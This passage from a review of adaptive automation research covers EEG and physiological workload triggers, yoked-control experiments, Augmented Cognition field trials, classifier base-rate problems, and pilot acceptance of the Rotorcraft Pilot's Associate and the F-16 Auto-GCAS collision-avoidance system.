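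The comparison with yoked controls is much less open to this objection, because a yoked participant takes over at the same moments as the adaptive partner and gets the same fresh start each time. Resets also cannot account for much of the difference between negative and positive feedback. With the invented numbers, the average error over a 19-second spell is 10.7, only 4 per cent higher than over a 14-second spell. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust some of the earlier gains, but it does not explain why the adaptive group in the 2001 experiment outperformed its yoked partners.

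### A second yoked experiment, with more to do

Bailey and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, tested the loop again on 40 students. Four could not manage the tasks and were excluded from the analysis. Half used the loop under negative feedback, and half were yoked controls. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials.

The participants had more to do than in 2001. Besides tracking, they had to keep two fuel tanks at a set level by turning pumps on and off. They also watched four gauges that an automatic system was supposed to correct. The system missed either 10 or 35 per cent of the faults, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. The screen also showed other instruments. At the end of each trial it went blank, and participants had to report the current readings of five instruments. This tested their situation awareness, which means knowing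 what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next.

EEG-driven switching had no significant effect on tracking, fuel management, fault detection or workload. The first two rows of the table give the averages from this experiment, and the last two come from a second experiment in which participants pressed a button to get help. Lower scores are better for the two error measures and for workload.

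| Group | Tracking error | Fuel error | Faults caught | Readings recalled | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG-driven switching | 29.8 | 159.8 | 87% | 68% | 58.6 |
| Yoked to the EEG group | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77% | 61% | 63.3 |
| Button-driven switching | 33.6 | 182.8 | 89% | 64% | 73.5 |
| Yoked to the button group | 27.2 | 127.7 | 82% | 71% | 60.5 |

The EEG group tracked slightly worse than its yoked partners. Individual scores varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from about a fifth less error with the EEG loop to about a third more. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected the reduction in error of nearly half that the 2001 figures seem to imply.

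Bailey and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to Freeman's comparison with positive feedback, which made the EEG loop look better than it was. But the 2001 experiment also used yoked controls and still found a benefit.

The extra tasks may be a better explanation. The engagement index measures a person's general state and cannot identify which task is causing it. When participants do little besides tracking, a low index probably means they are neglecting it. When they are also managing fuel and watching gauges, a high index might come from struggling with the pumps. Automating the tracking then frees some attention, which they may give to the pumps or the gauges, so the benefit could be divided among several scores and small in each. Bailey and colleagues suspected something similar, because the EEG group caught more faults than its partners but did worse with the fuel.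 The two loops would also have switched at different levels of engagement, because they used different baselines.

### The result for complacent participants

The only encouraging result concerned situation awareness. Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to everyday automated devices, and the researchers split them at the median by their potential for complacency. The more complacent half recalled 54.5 per cent of the instrument readings, and the less complacent half recalled 73.3 per cent. This gap was clear among the yoked participants, but in the EEG group, more and less complacent people recalled about the same amount.

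Bailey and colleagues infer that the loop may protect complacent people from losing track of the system. This is plausible, since someone who trusts the automation too readily might pay less attention to the instruments, and giving her back the joystick at the right time could restore that attention.

The statistics only partly support it. Complacent yoked participants recalled less than the less complacent participants in either group. But the published follow-up tests omit the most important comparison, between complacent participants with the EEG loop and complacent yoked participants. The researchers also tested for effects of several factors on five measures, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. The finding is worth another experiment focused on complacent people, but it is too uncertain to be the main evidence for EEG timing.

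### When operators choose the moment themselves

In the second experiment, Bailey and colleagues replaced the EEG trigger with the space bar. Another 40 students took part, and the analysis again included 36. Half could press the bar whenever they felt their tracking slipping, which made the system adaptable. The computer then tracked for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic spell in the first experiment. The other half were yoked to them and received the same help at the same moments without asking for it.

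The people with the button showed no statistically reliable advantage on any measure over their partners, who got help at arbitrary moments. They made 43 per cent more error on the fuel task and reported significantly higher workload, at 73.5 against 60.5. If good timing is valuable, they should have done better, because their own sense of when they needed help was presumably more accurate than any electrode reading.

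Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the work of managing the automation. The button users had to judge their own performance and decide when to ask for help while doing their other tasks. Rouse had made a similar argument from first principles when he proposed that the aid should start the change. The experiment gives his argument some empirical support, although the participants were students under moderate load, not overwhelmed pilots.

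Participants who pressed the button more often tracked worse and reported more workload. The researchers suggest that pressing it distracted them, but participants could just as well have pressed it more because they were struggling and had more reason to ask for help.

Bailey and colleagues then compared the EEG group directly with the button group. The only significant difference was in workload, which was 20 per cent lower with the EEG loop. This comparison is weaker than those with yoked partners because the two groups came from separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. The button users also left the tracking in automatic mode for only about 7 per cent of the time, whereas the computer did the tracking for nearly half of each trial in the 2001 experiment. If the EEG loop automated the tracking for a similar share of the time here, the EEG group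 may have reported less workload only because it had less tracking to do.

The two yoked groups make that explanation less likely. One followed the schedules from the EEG loop and the other followed the sparse schedules from the button, but their workload ratings were almost the same (63.3 and 60.5). The amount of automation seems to have made little difference to people who didn't control it, so the extra burden in the button group probably came from having to use the button. This favours a system that switches automatically, but a timer would also spare the operator the decision.

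### Aid for drone operators

The strongest result for timing comes from a more realistic task. For the dissertation *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (US Air Force Institute of Technology, 2005), Russell tested adaptive aiding in a simulator for armed drones. On a mission to suppress enemy air defences, operators had to find and select targets in radar images while also checking the condition of the aircraft and starting repairs.

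Instead of the NASA index, Russell used a neural network, a program that learns from examples which combinations of physiological signals accompany easy and difficult work. In preliminary tests with six operators, it usually classified their state more accurately than several other statistical techniques did. During the drone missions, the system changed the operators' task to help them when the network classified them as overloaded.

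Aid at these moments reduced missed weapons releases by 67 per cent, and each missed release meant a failed mission. Operators who received aid at random times performed no better than those who received none, so in this task the aid helped only when it was well timed.

The 67 per cent is a relative reduction. Missed releases would fall by about 67 per cent if they went from thirty to ten or from three to one, but the second case would be much weaker evidence. Missed releases still have an advantage over tracking error as an outcome, because each one is a mission failure rather than a slightly larger distance between a circle and a cross.

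Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment had a similar design. Ten operators each controlled four simulated drones, a neural network processed their EEG, heart and eye signals, and randomly timed aid again served as the control. The experiment came from the same programme of research as the dissertation, so treating the two as one line of evidence is safer.

The 2007 experiment also varied two choices that a designer still has to make if timing matters. One was whether to set the threshold for aid separately for each operator or use one threshold for the whole group. A common threshold is simpler, but a mission that overwhelms one person may be comfortable for another. A threshold based on the group average could leave the first person without help and interrupt the second unnecessarily.

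The experiment also included two rules for when to stop helping. Aid is supposed to lower the operator's workload, so the signals may have improved only because the aid was on. Withdrawing it as soon as they improve can then bring back the overload, which triggers the aid again. The NASA loop switched every fourteen seconds for much the same reason. Keeping the aid on longer avoids this cycle but may leave the operator with too little to do.

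### Where timing should matter most

The results of the three sets of experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In the drone simulator, task demands rose and fell. Operators had far more to do when they had radar images to search and a release point approaching than when their aircraft were still on their way. If an operator is overloaded for a quarter of a mission and the system gives aid at random for a quarter of it, three quarters of the aid comes when the operator is coping, and three quarters of the overload goes without help. Rouse's argument from queues leads to the same conclusion.

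On this reasoning, random aid should still have helped the drone operators slightly, because some of it would have arrived when they needed it. Their results were no better than those of unaided operators, so the benefit was probably too small to detect.

In the NASA tracking task, the circle drifted in much the same way throughout, so demands hardly changed and the system could respond only to changes in the participant's attention. Timing has less to offer in such a task, so the null result from Bailey and colleagues is not surprising. The large effect that Prinzel and colleagues found is harder to explain. It may be genuine in a simple task where a change in the index has only one likely cause. But each group had only twelve people, and the closest comparable experiment did not reproduce the effect. EEG timing probably gives at most a small advantage in steady work.

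The drone result is better evidence that timing matters than that the timing has to be based on physiological signals. If overload follows mission events, a much simpler trigger might have turned on aid at the same moments. A critical-events trigger could offer aid whenever a new set of radar images arrived or a drone came within a certain distance of its release point, and it would need no electrodes. Random aid is a weak comparison because nobody would deliberately build a system that helped at random. A physiological trigger would have to outperform a sensible list of events, and its best chance would be with operators who differ in how much they can handle, or whose capacity changes from one hour to the next.

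## What made workload triggers fire at the wrong time?

A physiological trigger can outperform a sensible list of mission events only if it usually fires when the operator needs help. It can fire when no help is needed, miss an overload, fire too late, or switch on and off rapidly. If it fires after the worst of an overload has passed, a pilot on an instrument approach has already solved the problem and now has to work out what the autopilot is doing. With rapid switching, the autopilot takes the controls, returns them and takes them again within seconds.

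Accuracy figures for workload classifiers usually cover only false and missed triggers, not how often control switches. Suppose a classifier judges a pilot's workload once a second and is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random. In a minute of steady flying, it makes about six errors. Each isolated error switches control and then switches it back, so control can change up to twelve times a minute. Averaging the readings over a longer window removes most of these changes but delays the trigger.

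### Theta has more than one meaning

In NASA's engagement index, theta is in the denominator, so a rise in theta counts as a loss of engagement. Prinzel and colleagues supported this with a 1993 study in which theta decreased as the task became harder. Other researchers have found that theta increases under heavy workload, especially over the front of the head. Both results could be right, since theta may accompany both drowsiness and some kinds of hard concentration. A rise in theta lowers the index in either case, even though the two states require opposite responses.

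The conflict later appeared within a single system. Honeywell Laboratories was working on Augmented Cognition, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA to build equipment that adapts to its user's mental state. *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) describes five "cognitive gauges" for soldiers. One was NASA's engagement index. Another, the executive load index, added theta to delta (a slower rhythm) and divided the sum by alpha. A rise in theta across the scalp would therefore lower the engagement reading and raise the load reading. The gauges used different electrodes, so each may have been valid for its own part of the scalp.

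Pope and colleagues chose the engagement index with a test showing that it responds when someone takes over a light tracking task. That test provides little evidence of how the index responds when a heavy task becomes heavier.

The participant in the earlier worked example had a baseline of 7.8. While she tracked by hand, theta made up 30 per cent of her EEG power, alpha 24 per cent and beta 27 per cent, for an index of 10.0. If extra tasks then overloaded her, theta might rise to 42 per cent and alpha fall to 18 per cent. Beta would fall to 21 per cent, if only because the software expresses each band as a share of the total. Her index would be 20 × 21 / (42 + 18), or 7.0, which is below her baseline. The system would therefore classify her as disengaged and leave her with the joystick, or give it back to her if the computer had it. Cleaner sensors would not help, because the error is in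 how the system interprets the index.

### Errors from the switching rule and the averaging window

The slope rule of 1995 automated the task for anyone whose engagement was rising, however low it still was, so it would have failed even with a perfect signal. NASA's researchers replaced that rule with a baseline, but Honeywell's executive load gauge again measured change. It compared each two-second reading with the average of the previous 20 seconds and reported whether load was rising, falling or steady. A soldier who had been overloaded for half a minute could therefore register as steady. This suited the gauge's purpose, which was to detect whether a message had just made the listener work, but it would have made the gauge a poor trigger for relieving a long overload.

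Averaging windows cause a different error. In the self-regulation study, Prinzel and colleagues averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds. Suppose a pilot has a baseline of 7.8 and a steady index of 5.0, and a burst of radio calls raises his readings to 10.0 for 24 seconds. The window holds 20 readings, so each high reading raises the average by 0.25. The average first exceeds the baseline on the twelfth update, just as the burst ends. It stays at 8.0 until the high readings begin to leave the window 18 seconds later, then falls below the baseline. Under the plain baseline rule, the pilot would get help only during the 18 seconds after the burst. A shorter burst at the same level would never trigger the system.

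Frequent updates can hide such delays. One of the Honeywell gauges estimated arousal from the heartbeat and produced a new value four times a second, but each value drew on 16, 32 or 64 seconds of heartbeats. The gauge also needed a further minute of results before it gave its first score.

### Movement, people and days

NASA's participants sat at a desk, and Bailey and colleagues usually had to discard less than 1 per cent of their EEG data, but soldiers run, talk and carry equipment. *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques from the Laboratory to Field Settings* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2007) lists eye movements, muscle activity, speech, shocks and swaying cables among the sources of noise, which can easily hide the much weaker signals from the brain.

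Their software filtered out noise at frequencies outside the range of interest. Noise inside that range was harder to remove. If another sensor recorded the noise, as an eye sensor records blinks, the software could subtract it. Otherwise, the software had to estimate the noise or reject the affected data. Rejecting data avoids a false reading but leaves the system with no recent data to act on, and soldiers may well move most when they are busiest.

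People also differ in which signals reflect their workload. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System Driven by Real-Time Assessment*, expected only some of their gauges to work for any given person. They therefore counted workload as high if any one of three gauges (engagement, arousal or stress) read high. This reduces missed triggers but increases false ones. If each gauge wrongly read high 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 27 per cent of the time.

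The same person's signals also change over time. By 2007 Dorneich and colleagues had concluded that a classifier needs measurements from each individual and regular new baselines to stay accurate. Each new baseline takes time and must be recorded while the operator's state is known, which is hard to arrange during a mission.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

In 2003, Wilson and Russell reported one of the better laboratory results. A neural network used 43 features of brain, eye, heart and breathing signals to classify the state of seven people in real time as they worked on the Multi-Attribute Task battery. It was right 85 per cent of the time in a baseline condition, 82 per cent at low task difficulty and 86 per cent at high difficulty.

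Suppose an operator has a high workload for 10 per cent of a shift and a low workload for the rest, and the system offers help whenever the network classifies a reading as high load. Of 1,000 readings, 100 come from high load, and the network classifies 86 of them correctly. It misclassifies 162 of the 900 low-load readings. If it classifies all 162 as high load, the system offers help 248 times, and only 86 of those offers, or about 35 per cent, are correct.

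The result depends heavily on how common high load is:

| Share of time at high load | Share of triggers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 2% | 9% |

The first row represents an experiment that gives easy and hard tasks equal time. The same classifier could therefore look dependable in the laboratory but be wrong most of the time on a quiet shift.

The 35 per cent figure is a simplified estimate and is probably too low for this network. The network chose among three states, so some of its errors at low difficulty were presumably "baseline" readings, which would not trigger help. If half of those errors were baseline readings, just over half of the triggers would be correct. The calculation also treats seven people as one average operator and every reading as a separate trigger, whereas a real system would smooth the readings first.

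Designers of alarms had already faced this problem. In Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock analysed collision warnings for cars. They considered a system that detects over 99 per cent of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent of other situations. If one situation in a thousand is an impending collision, only one alarm in six is genuine. They thought people would attend to alarms only if more than half were genuine. They proposed that designers choose the proportion of genuine alarms they need, then use the known frequency of the danger to set the alarm threshold.

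Applying this method to Wilson and Russell's figures shows that reducing false triggers by raising the threshold would make the system miss more high load. The calculation again assumes that high load takes up 10 per cent of the time and that every error at low load is a misclassification as high load. It also assumes, as signal detection theory usually does, that readings at low and high load form two bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until half the triggers are correct would increase the share of high load that the system misses from 14 to about 28 per cent. For 80 per cent of the triggers to be correct, the system would have to miss about 62 per cent. With signals of this quality, adjusting the threshold cannot make both false triggers and misses rare.

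### What a wrong trigger costs

The self-regulation report by Prinzel and colleagues claims that switching makes performance worse except at very low or very high load. If that is right, a false trigger leaves performance worse than no switch would.

The evidence for the claim is hard to find. The abstract cites a 1997 paper by Prinzel, Hadley, Freeman and Mikulka for it and refers to levels of workload. The introduction cites a 1999 paper by the same four people and refers to six levels of engagement, measured by EEG. The only paper by these four in the reference list is the conference paper on short cycles of automation in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, with Hadley as first author. It reports the experiment described earlier, in which nine people tracked a target on fixed schedules of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. That experiment had no EEG trigger and did not compare levels of engagement, so it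 cannot support the claim. The result may come from another experiment by the group, but the citation does not identify it.

Dorneich and colleagues nevertheless cited the claim as their reason for dividing engagement into only two levels, low and high, in their 2004 system.

Hadley and his colleagues' paper does contain good evidence of a narrower drawback, which appeared in the first five seconds after people took back the joystick. Tracking error in those seconds was highest with 15-second cycles, at 23.3, against 19.3 with 30-second cycles and 17.8 with 60-second ones. Over the whole trial the order was reversed, with errors of 10.9 for 15-second cycles, 13.7 for 30-second and 14.0 for 60-second. These figures also count against the idea that the automation handed people a neatly centred target, since their errors were largest just after the handover.

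Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, made a similar check on their pilots. Short cycles improved tracking overall, but cycle length made no difference in the 15 seconds after each period of automation. The researchers concluded that excessively short cycles are disruptive.

Taking over can impair performance for longer in a car. In another paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, Desmond, Hancock and Monette had 40 people complete one manual and one automated drive in a simulator. During the automated drive, the automation failed three times and the car veered towards the edge of the lane. During the manual drive, gusts of wind pushed the car equally hard. Drivers steered less accurately after the failures than after the gusts, mainly in the first 20 seconds. The same happened in a second study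 of 11 drivers who kept their hands on the wheel throughout. A false trigger that suddenly returns control for no apparent reason puts a driver in much the same position as an automation failure. If a system switches every fourteen seconds, as NASA's did, and recovery takes much of that time, the operator may rarely perform at her best.

### Augmented Cognition leaves the laboratory

DARPA's programme began with many gauges and relatively easy tasks. In a joint test in 2003, 11 of 20 gauges detected changes in mental activity during the task, according to a later review by Dorneich and colleagues.

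Honeywell then used five gauges to control a soldier's incoming messages. In the 2004 experiment, 12 men played platoon leaders in a video game. They had to reach an objective, shoot enemies but not their own men, and deal with radio traffic. Before each message, the system read three gauges and chose whether to play it, play it with a more noticeable tone, show it as text, or hold it until after the mission. After a message, it read the other two gauges and repeated the message if the player seemed to have had too little attention to spare for it.

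Under high workload, the men understood more messages and were more aware of their situation with the system than without it. Dorneich and colleagues report that the system repeated most of the messages the men had missed, with an acceptable number of false alarms. But the men took significantly longer to reach the objective. This was partly because some of them stopped when they heard a warning tone and waited for the message, which could be dangerous in a real raid.

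The next virtual experiment added aids for navigation, medical evacuation and spotting targets. Message comprehension improved by 100 per cent and situation awareness by 125 per cent. Yet according to the 2007 review, the gauges of this period were not reliable or specific enough for moment-to-moment decisions. Both can be true if the aids were useful even when poorly timed. A vibrating belt that points the way, for example, helps anyone on an unfamiliar street. The 2004 experiment compared the system with no system and had no yoked group, so it could not separate the value of the aids from the value of the trigger.

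Moving outdoors required new equipment. The first Honeywell experiment with an adaptive aid needed seven powerful computers wired together. By the last one, soldiers wore a wireless cap with six EEG channels instead of a cabled system with 32, and a single mobile computer processed the data. A trial in a wooded field used EEG to control the message and navigation aids, which led to significant improvements. In the final test, soldiers carried out missions at an urban training site at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test centre in Maryland. A classifier that combined brain and heart signals separated high from low workload with 83 to 95 per cent accuracy.

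This is impressive for people moving freely, but the task was easier than triggering automation. The researchers wanted to detect periods of high or low workload that lasted five to ten minutes, so a half-minute delay would matter little. They also had no direct measure of the soldiers' true workload, so in the field they relied on expert observers, or on soldiers who later watched video of the mission and rated themselves. The classifier's accuracy is therefore its agreement with human judgment. At Aberdeen, the system reported the soldiers' state to a commander and did not change their tasks itself, so the commander could ignore a reading that looked wrong.

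When high load is rare, the difference between 83 and 95 per cent accuracy also has a large effect on the share of triggers that are correct. If high load occurs 10 per cent of the time and the classifier is equally accurate in both states, about 35 per cent of triggers are correct at 83 per cent accuracy, and about 68 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy.

### Making errors rarer or cheaper

Researchers also tried to improve the triggering decision itself by replacing the slope with a baseline, setting thresholds for each individual, and combining brain and heart signals before classifying them. Pattern-recognition software did better than the separate gauges, but early versions needed long training sessions.

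A designer still has to decide how much strain is too much. Stephen Fairclough and Robert Graham proposed an outside standard in another paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, for a European system called SAVE, meant to detect impaired drivers. They had some men drive a simulator after losing sleep and others after drinking enough to approach or exceed the British legal limit for alcohol. The point where tired driving became as bad as illegal drunk driving could then serve as the threshold. Workload has no legal limit, but a designer could similarly set the threshold where performance falls to a level everyone agrees is unacceptable.

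SAVE would also warn the driver about small or brief lapses, and would take control and stop the car only for large or sustained ones. Taking control requires stronger evidence because a false takeover might cause an accident, while a false warning is annoying.

Honeywell's designers reasoned similarly. Their system treated a message as understood only if both relevant gauges indicated that it was, because hearing an order twice does less harm than missing it. Once the navigation belt came on, it stayed on until the soldier reached safety, since switching it off when workload fell could leave him lost. The evacuation aid sent only the most critical facts about casualties, and using it could leave a platoon leader knowing less about his own team. Dorneich and colleagues therefore reserved it for times when workload was high enough, and performance poor enough, to make that loss acceptable.

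The self-regulation study trained operators to control their engagement in order to reduce the number of triggers. The system made the tracking task harder when the index fell more than one standard deviation below the participant's baseline, and automated it when the index rose more than one above. In a 30-minute trial, the trained operators caused an average of 19 task changes, compared with about 40 in both the untrained group and the group given false feedback. Their tracking error after a change was also lower, at 9.9, compared with 15.4 for the untrained group and 16.9 for the false-feedback group.

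Better control of attention may not fully explain the successful group's results, because during training that group had also seen accurate scores for their tracking, while the others saw false scores or none. The groups performed alike in a short practice session just before the test, which makes a simple difference in tracking skill less likely, but each group had only six people. The EEG results are also puzzling because the untrained group's index averaged almost 13 points above baseline, yet the system automated the task only about a tenth of the time.

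The interviews afterwards revealed a problem that tracking scores do not measure. Participants in the two unsuccessful groups said they had not felt disengaged when the system gave them the harder task. They did not know why the task had changed or how to change it back.

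## Did operators accept automation that changed control by itself?

Some participants in the self-regulation study could not tell why their task had changed, and they had no obvious way to object. In NASA's tracking experiments, too, the loop set the mode and participants had to work in it. Such experiments can show whether switching helps someone track a circle, but not whether pilots would leave the system on if they could turn it off.

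Researchers can measure acceptance in several ways. They can ask operators how much they like a system, count how often operators override it by reversing a particular change, or record whether they switch it off altogether. They can also follow its use over months, after the novelty has worn off and pilots have heard about each other's experiences. These measures may give conflicting results. A pilot might praise a system in a questionnaire but override it every few minutes, or dislike it but leave it on because he is too busy to open the menu.

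### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

In the early 1980s, the US Air Force began work on a "Pilot's Associate", a set of programs that would follow the mission, work out what the pilot was trying to do, and adjust the displays and automation to suit. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) counted more than 15 major programmes based on this idea, in at least five countries, at a total cost of at least 240 million dollars. An associate had some authority to act without an order and to interrupt the pilot.

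The US Army's version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, was for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters and cost about 80 million dollars. Miller and Hannen's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999) describes the part the pilots saw, the Cockpit Information Manager, which chose the pages on each pilot's three screens, the map's symbols and zoom level, and where pop-up windows opened.

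To choose well, the manager needed information about what the crew was doing. It started with a network of tasks representing the mission plan. During the flight, events and pilot actions marked tasks as started or finished. For instance, if the sensors picked up an unexpected enemy, the network activated a task called "actions on contact". Sensors can miss threats such as small-arms fire, so another program, the intent estimator, compared the crew's behaviour with stored templates. If a pilot began evasive manoeuvres, swung the weapons round and started talking on the radio, the estimator could infer that the crew had met an enemy that no sensor had detected.

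Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the manager worked out a new arrangement of the cockpit. It listed the information each task needed, gave the most important tasks priority on the screens, and estimated the resulting workload. It also penalized each departure from what the pilots expected to see. If time allowed, it tried other arrangements and kept the one with the best score. On contact with an enemy, it would typically remove the route markings from the map, add threat symbols and zoom in on the area around the threat. This was a hybrid trigger among the five kinds that Parasuraman and his colleagues named in 1992, combining critical events with a model of the operator.

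The estimator could be wrong, since a pilot who swerves may intend to fly past the threat and continue the mission. Earlier associates had given pilots no direct way to see what the system had inferred. In the Army's cockpit, each instrument panel had four small lighted buttons that displayed in words the system's estimate of the current mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the system itself. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter the correct task.

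### What the helicopter pilots said and did

Eight pilots, flying as four crews, tried the system in a full mission simulator in early 1998. Each had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator over two weeks. Every crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. The crews had advanced sensors and targeting equipment on every flight, but had the associate for only half of these. This comparison is stricter than one with an ordinary helicopter, because the new equipment alone could not produce a difference.

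Miller and Hannen mainly measured how much pilots liked the automation. On a scale from 1 to 5, three of the four display functions averaged at least 3.5, the level the researchers had set in advance as satisfactory. Pilots thought the manager "frequently" gave them the right information at the right time, and almost always found its behaviour predictable. Their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX averaged 46 with the associate and 57 without it.

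The questionnaire also asked pilots to recall how often they had made overrides, and their answers fell between "seldom" and "now and then". On average, they said the intent estimator frequently recognised contact with an enemy when it should have, but also did so between "seldom" and "now and then" when they meant to fly on. They nevertheless rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, higher than they rated most of the automation. Miller and Hannen suggest that pilots were more willing to tolerate the mistakes because the automation behaved predictably and they could see and correct its inference. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every crew with the associate also had the buttons.

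Pilots could turn off any of the functions before or during a mission, and all eight left everything on throughout the full missions. This is a more convincing sign of acceptance than a rating, because an irritated pilot could easily have turned a function off. However, the system's builders ran the trial, and pilots who had come to evaluate the system had a reason to leave it on. Each crew also flew only two full missions with it, too few to show whether acceptance would last.

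A more important limit for adaptive automation is that the simulation did not include task reallocation. The designers had intended the manager to reallocate tasks as well, but the researchers ran out of time and money to include this function. For a report on an enemy sighting, for example, the pilots might have authorised three arrangements in advance: the copilot writes it, the automation writes it for the copilot to approve, or the automation writes and sends it alone. The manager would then have chosen among them according to workload and the pilots' preferences. The eight pilots accepted a machine that rearranged their screens, but the simulation did not test whether they would accept one that took over part of their work.

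The broader record is less favourable. In their review of the associate programmes, Miller and Dorneich report that operators in realistic settings were often unwilling to use an associate unless they could control or at least override it. They also found that users often changed their minds about how they wanted to work with an associate after even a short time with a real one. Opinion surveys conducted before a system exists are therefore weak evidence of whether operators will accept it.

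### A system that takes the controls of an F-16

Fighter pilots have had to decide whether to accept a much more drastic change of control. The US Air Force's F-16s have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. It is meant to save pilots who have lost consciousness in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up.

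The approaching ground, a critical event, triggers the system, which does not estimate the pilot's state. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides for air-safety investigators, dates the start of development to 1983 or earlier and reports "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite the lives the system might save. Joseph Lyons, who studies trust in machines at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially did not like a system that takes full control.

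Warnings would have left the pilot in command, but earlier warning systems had failed to prevent enough crashes. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) give three reasons in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*: warnings are prone to false alarms, which erode trust; an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning; and a disoriented pilot may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

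The designers of Auto-GCAS followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Because avoiding collisions ranked last, even though it was the system's purpose, engineers could not make the system safer by having it pull up earlier if that would interrupt a pilot who was deliberately flying low.

They therefore needed to know when a pull-up counts as an interruption. Previous projects had defined this by height above the ground, which is a poor guide. An aircraft flying level 300 metres above a plain is in no danger, while one descending at 150 metres a second from the same height will hit the ground in two seconds. The Auto-GCAS team measured time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the researchers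 could tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

The team called the resulting window a nuisance budget. It begins when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. If pilots object to any recovery that starts more than a second and a half before that last moment (an invented figure), the system has a second and a half in which to act. A pilot who is awake and attentive will almost always have pulled up before the window begins, so nearly everyone still descending at that point needs help.

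Auto-GCAS avoids the many false triggers that a workload classifier produces when overload is rare, because it waits until the last second or two of a dive. Until then, pilots who are about to crash look like pilots who are flying low on purpose. Waiting allowed the designers to keep false triggers very rare and still aim to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash in the historical record. Overload may have no equivalent moment, since a pilot can fall behind gradually without ever reaching a state that he would have been certain to avoid.

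### What fighter pilots came to think of it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had made them trust or distrust the system. The absence of false alarms came first. The pilots also mentioned the system's reliability in testing and the familiarity of the manoeuvre, which they had trained to fly themselves. Two arrowheads on the head-up display also helped. They move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery and meet when the system is about to act, so the pilot can see a takeover coming.

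The interviews measured attitudes but did not record overrides or how often pilots switched the system off. Test pilots are also an unusual group because they had repeatedly seen the system work and belonged to the organisation developing it. Niedober and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the same project, attribute its success partly to a strong alignment between the engineers and the test pilots. Pilots in ordinary squadrons, who receive the finished system with a software update, don't have that relationship with the engineers.

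For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They asked how the pilots' opinions had formed and changed, what stories they had heard about the system, and whether it had affected how they flew. According to a presentation to the National Academies, researchers in the programme interviewed or surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. This work comes closest to measuring acceptance over time, although pilots' accounts of their opinions are not a record of how they used the switch.

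By 2017 the system had four confirmed saves, according to ASASI, whose slides list the system's visibility among the things that built trust. A save is persuasive partly because other pilots can look at the aircraft's path and see that it was heading for the ground. When automation takes over a task because of a pilot's EEG, the pilot has no comparable evidence to check. The F-16 case shows that professionals can come to accept a machine that takes control, but it gives little reason to expect them to accept a trigger based on the operator's inner state.

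Operators can also become too accepting of the automation. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more recklessly or use it as a combat tool. The arrowheads could make this easier by showing how much room is left. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, so a change in behaviour could offset the safety the system was meant to add.

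### Who should have the authority?

Like the F-16 pilots, some researchers objected to automation that changed control by itself. In 1994 Charles Billings and David Woods argued that adaptive systems take authority away from the operator. Their objection applies even to a trigger that is always right, because the operator would still be responsible for a division of work that somebody else had chosen.

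Miller and Dorneich give three moral, legal and practical reasons to take the point seriously. A pilot who is responsible for what the aircraft does must have the final say over it. In war, they understand the law to require a human decision on the use of force, and a system that controls what the human sees may weaken that decision. They also write that highly trained people in life-threatening situations "resent, and will resist, this loss of control". Miller and Dorneich present these reasons as personal opinion, though Miller had worked on associate systems for 17 years. They advise designers not to rely too heavily on inferences about the operator's state or intentions.

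The reply goes back to Rouse's point that an overloaded operator cannot spare the effort to ask for help. Dorneich and colleagues extended the argument in 2007, writing that physiological triggers might bring aid "even before the operator knows he or she is getting into trouble". In that case the operator could not ask even with effort to spare. Dorneich had co-written the warning against inferred states only a year earlier, which is a little awkward, but the two statements are compatible if the operator can easily refuse the early aid.

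The reply is strong when the operator is unconscious. It is weaker when a pilot is merely very busy, because he could have given the order an hour before the overload. The associate programmes widely used this kind of advance approval. Pilots generally approved specific behaviours on the ground before the mission, and the system could then trigger them itself without interrupting the pilots.

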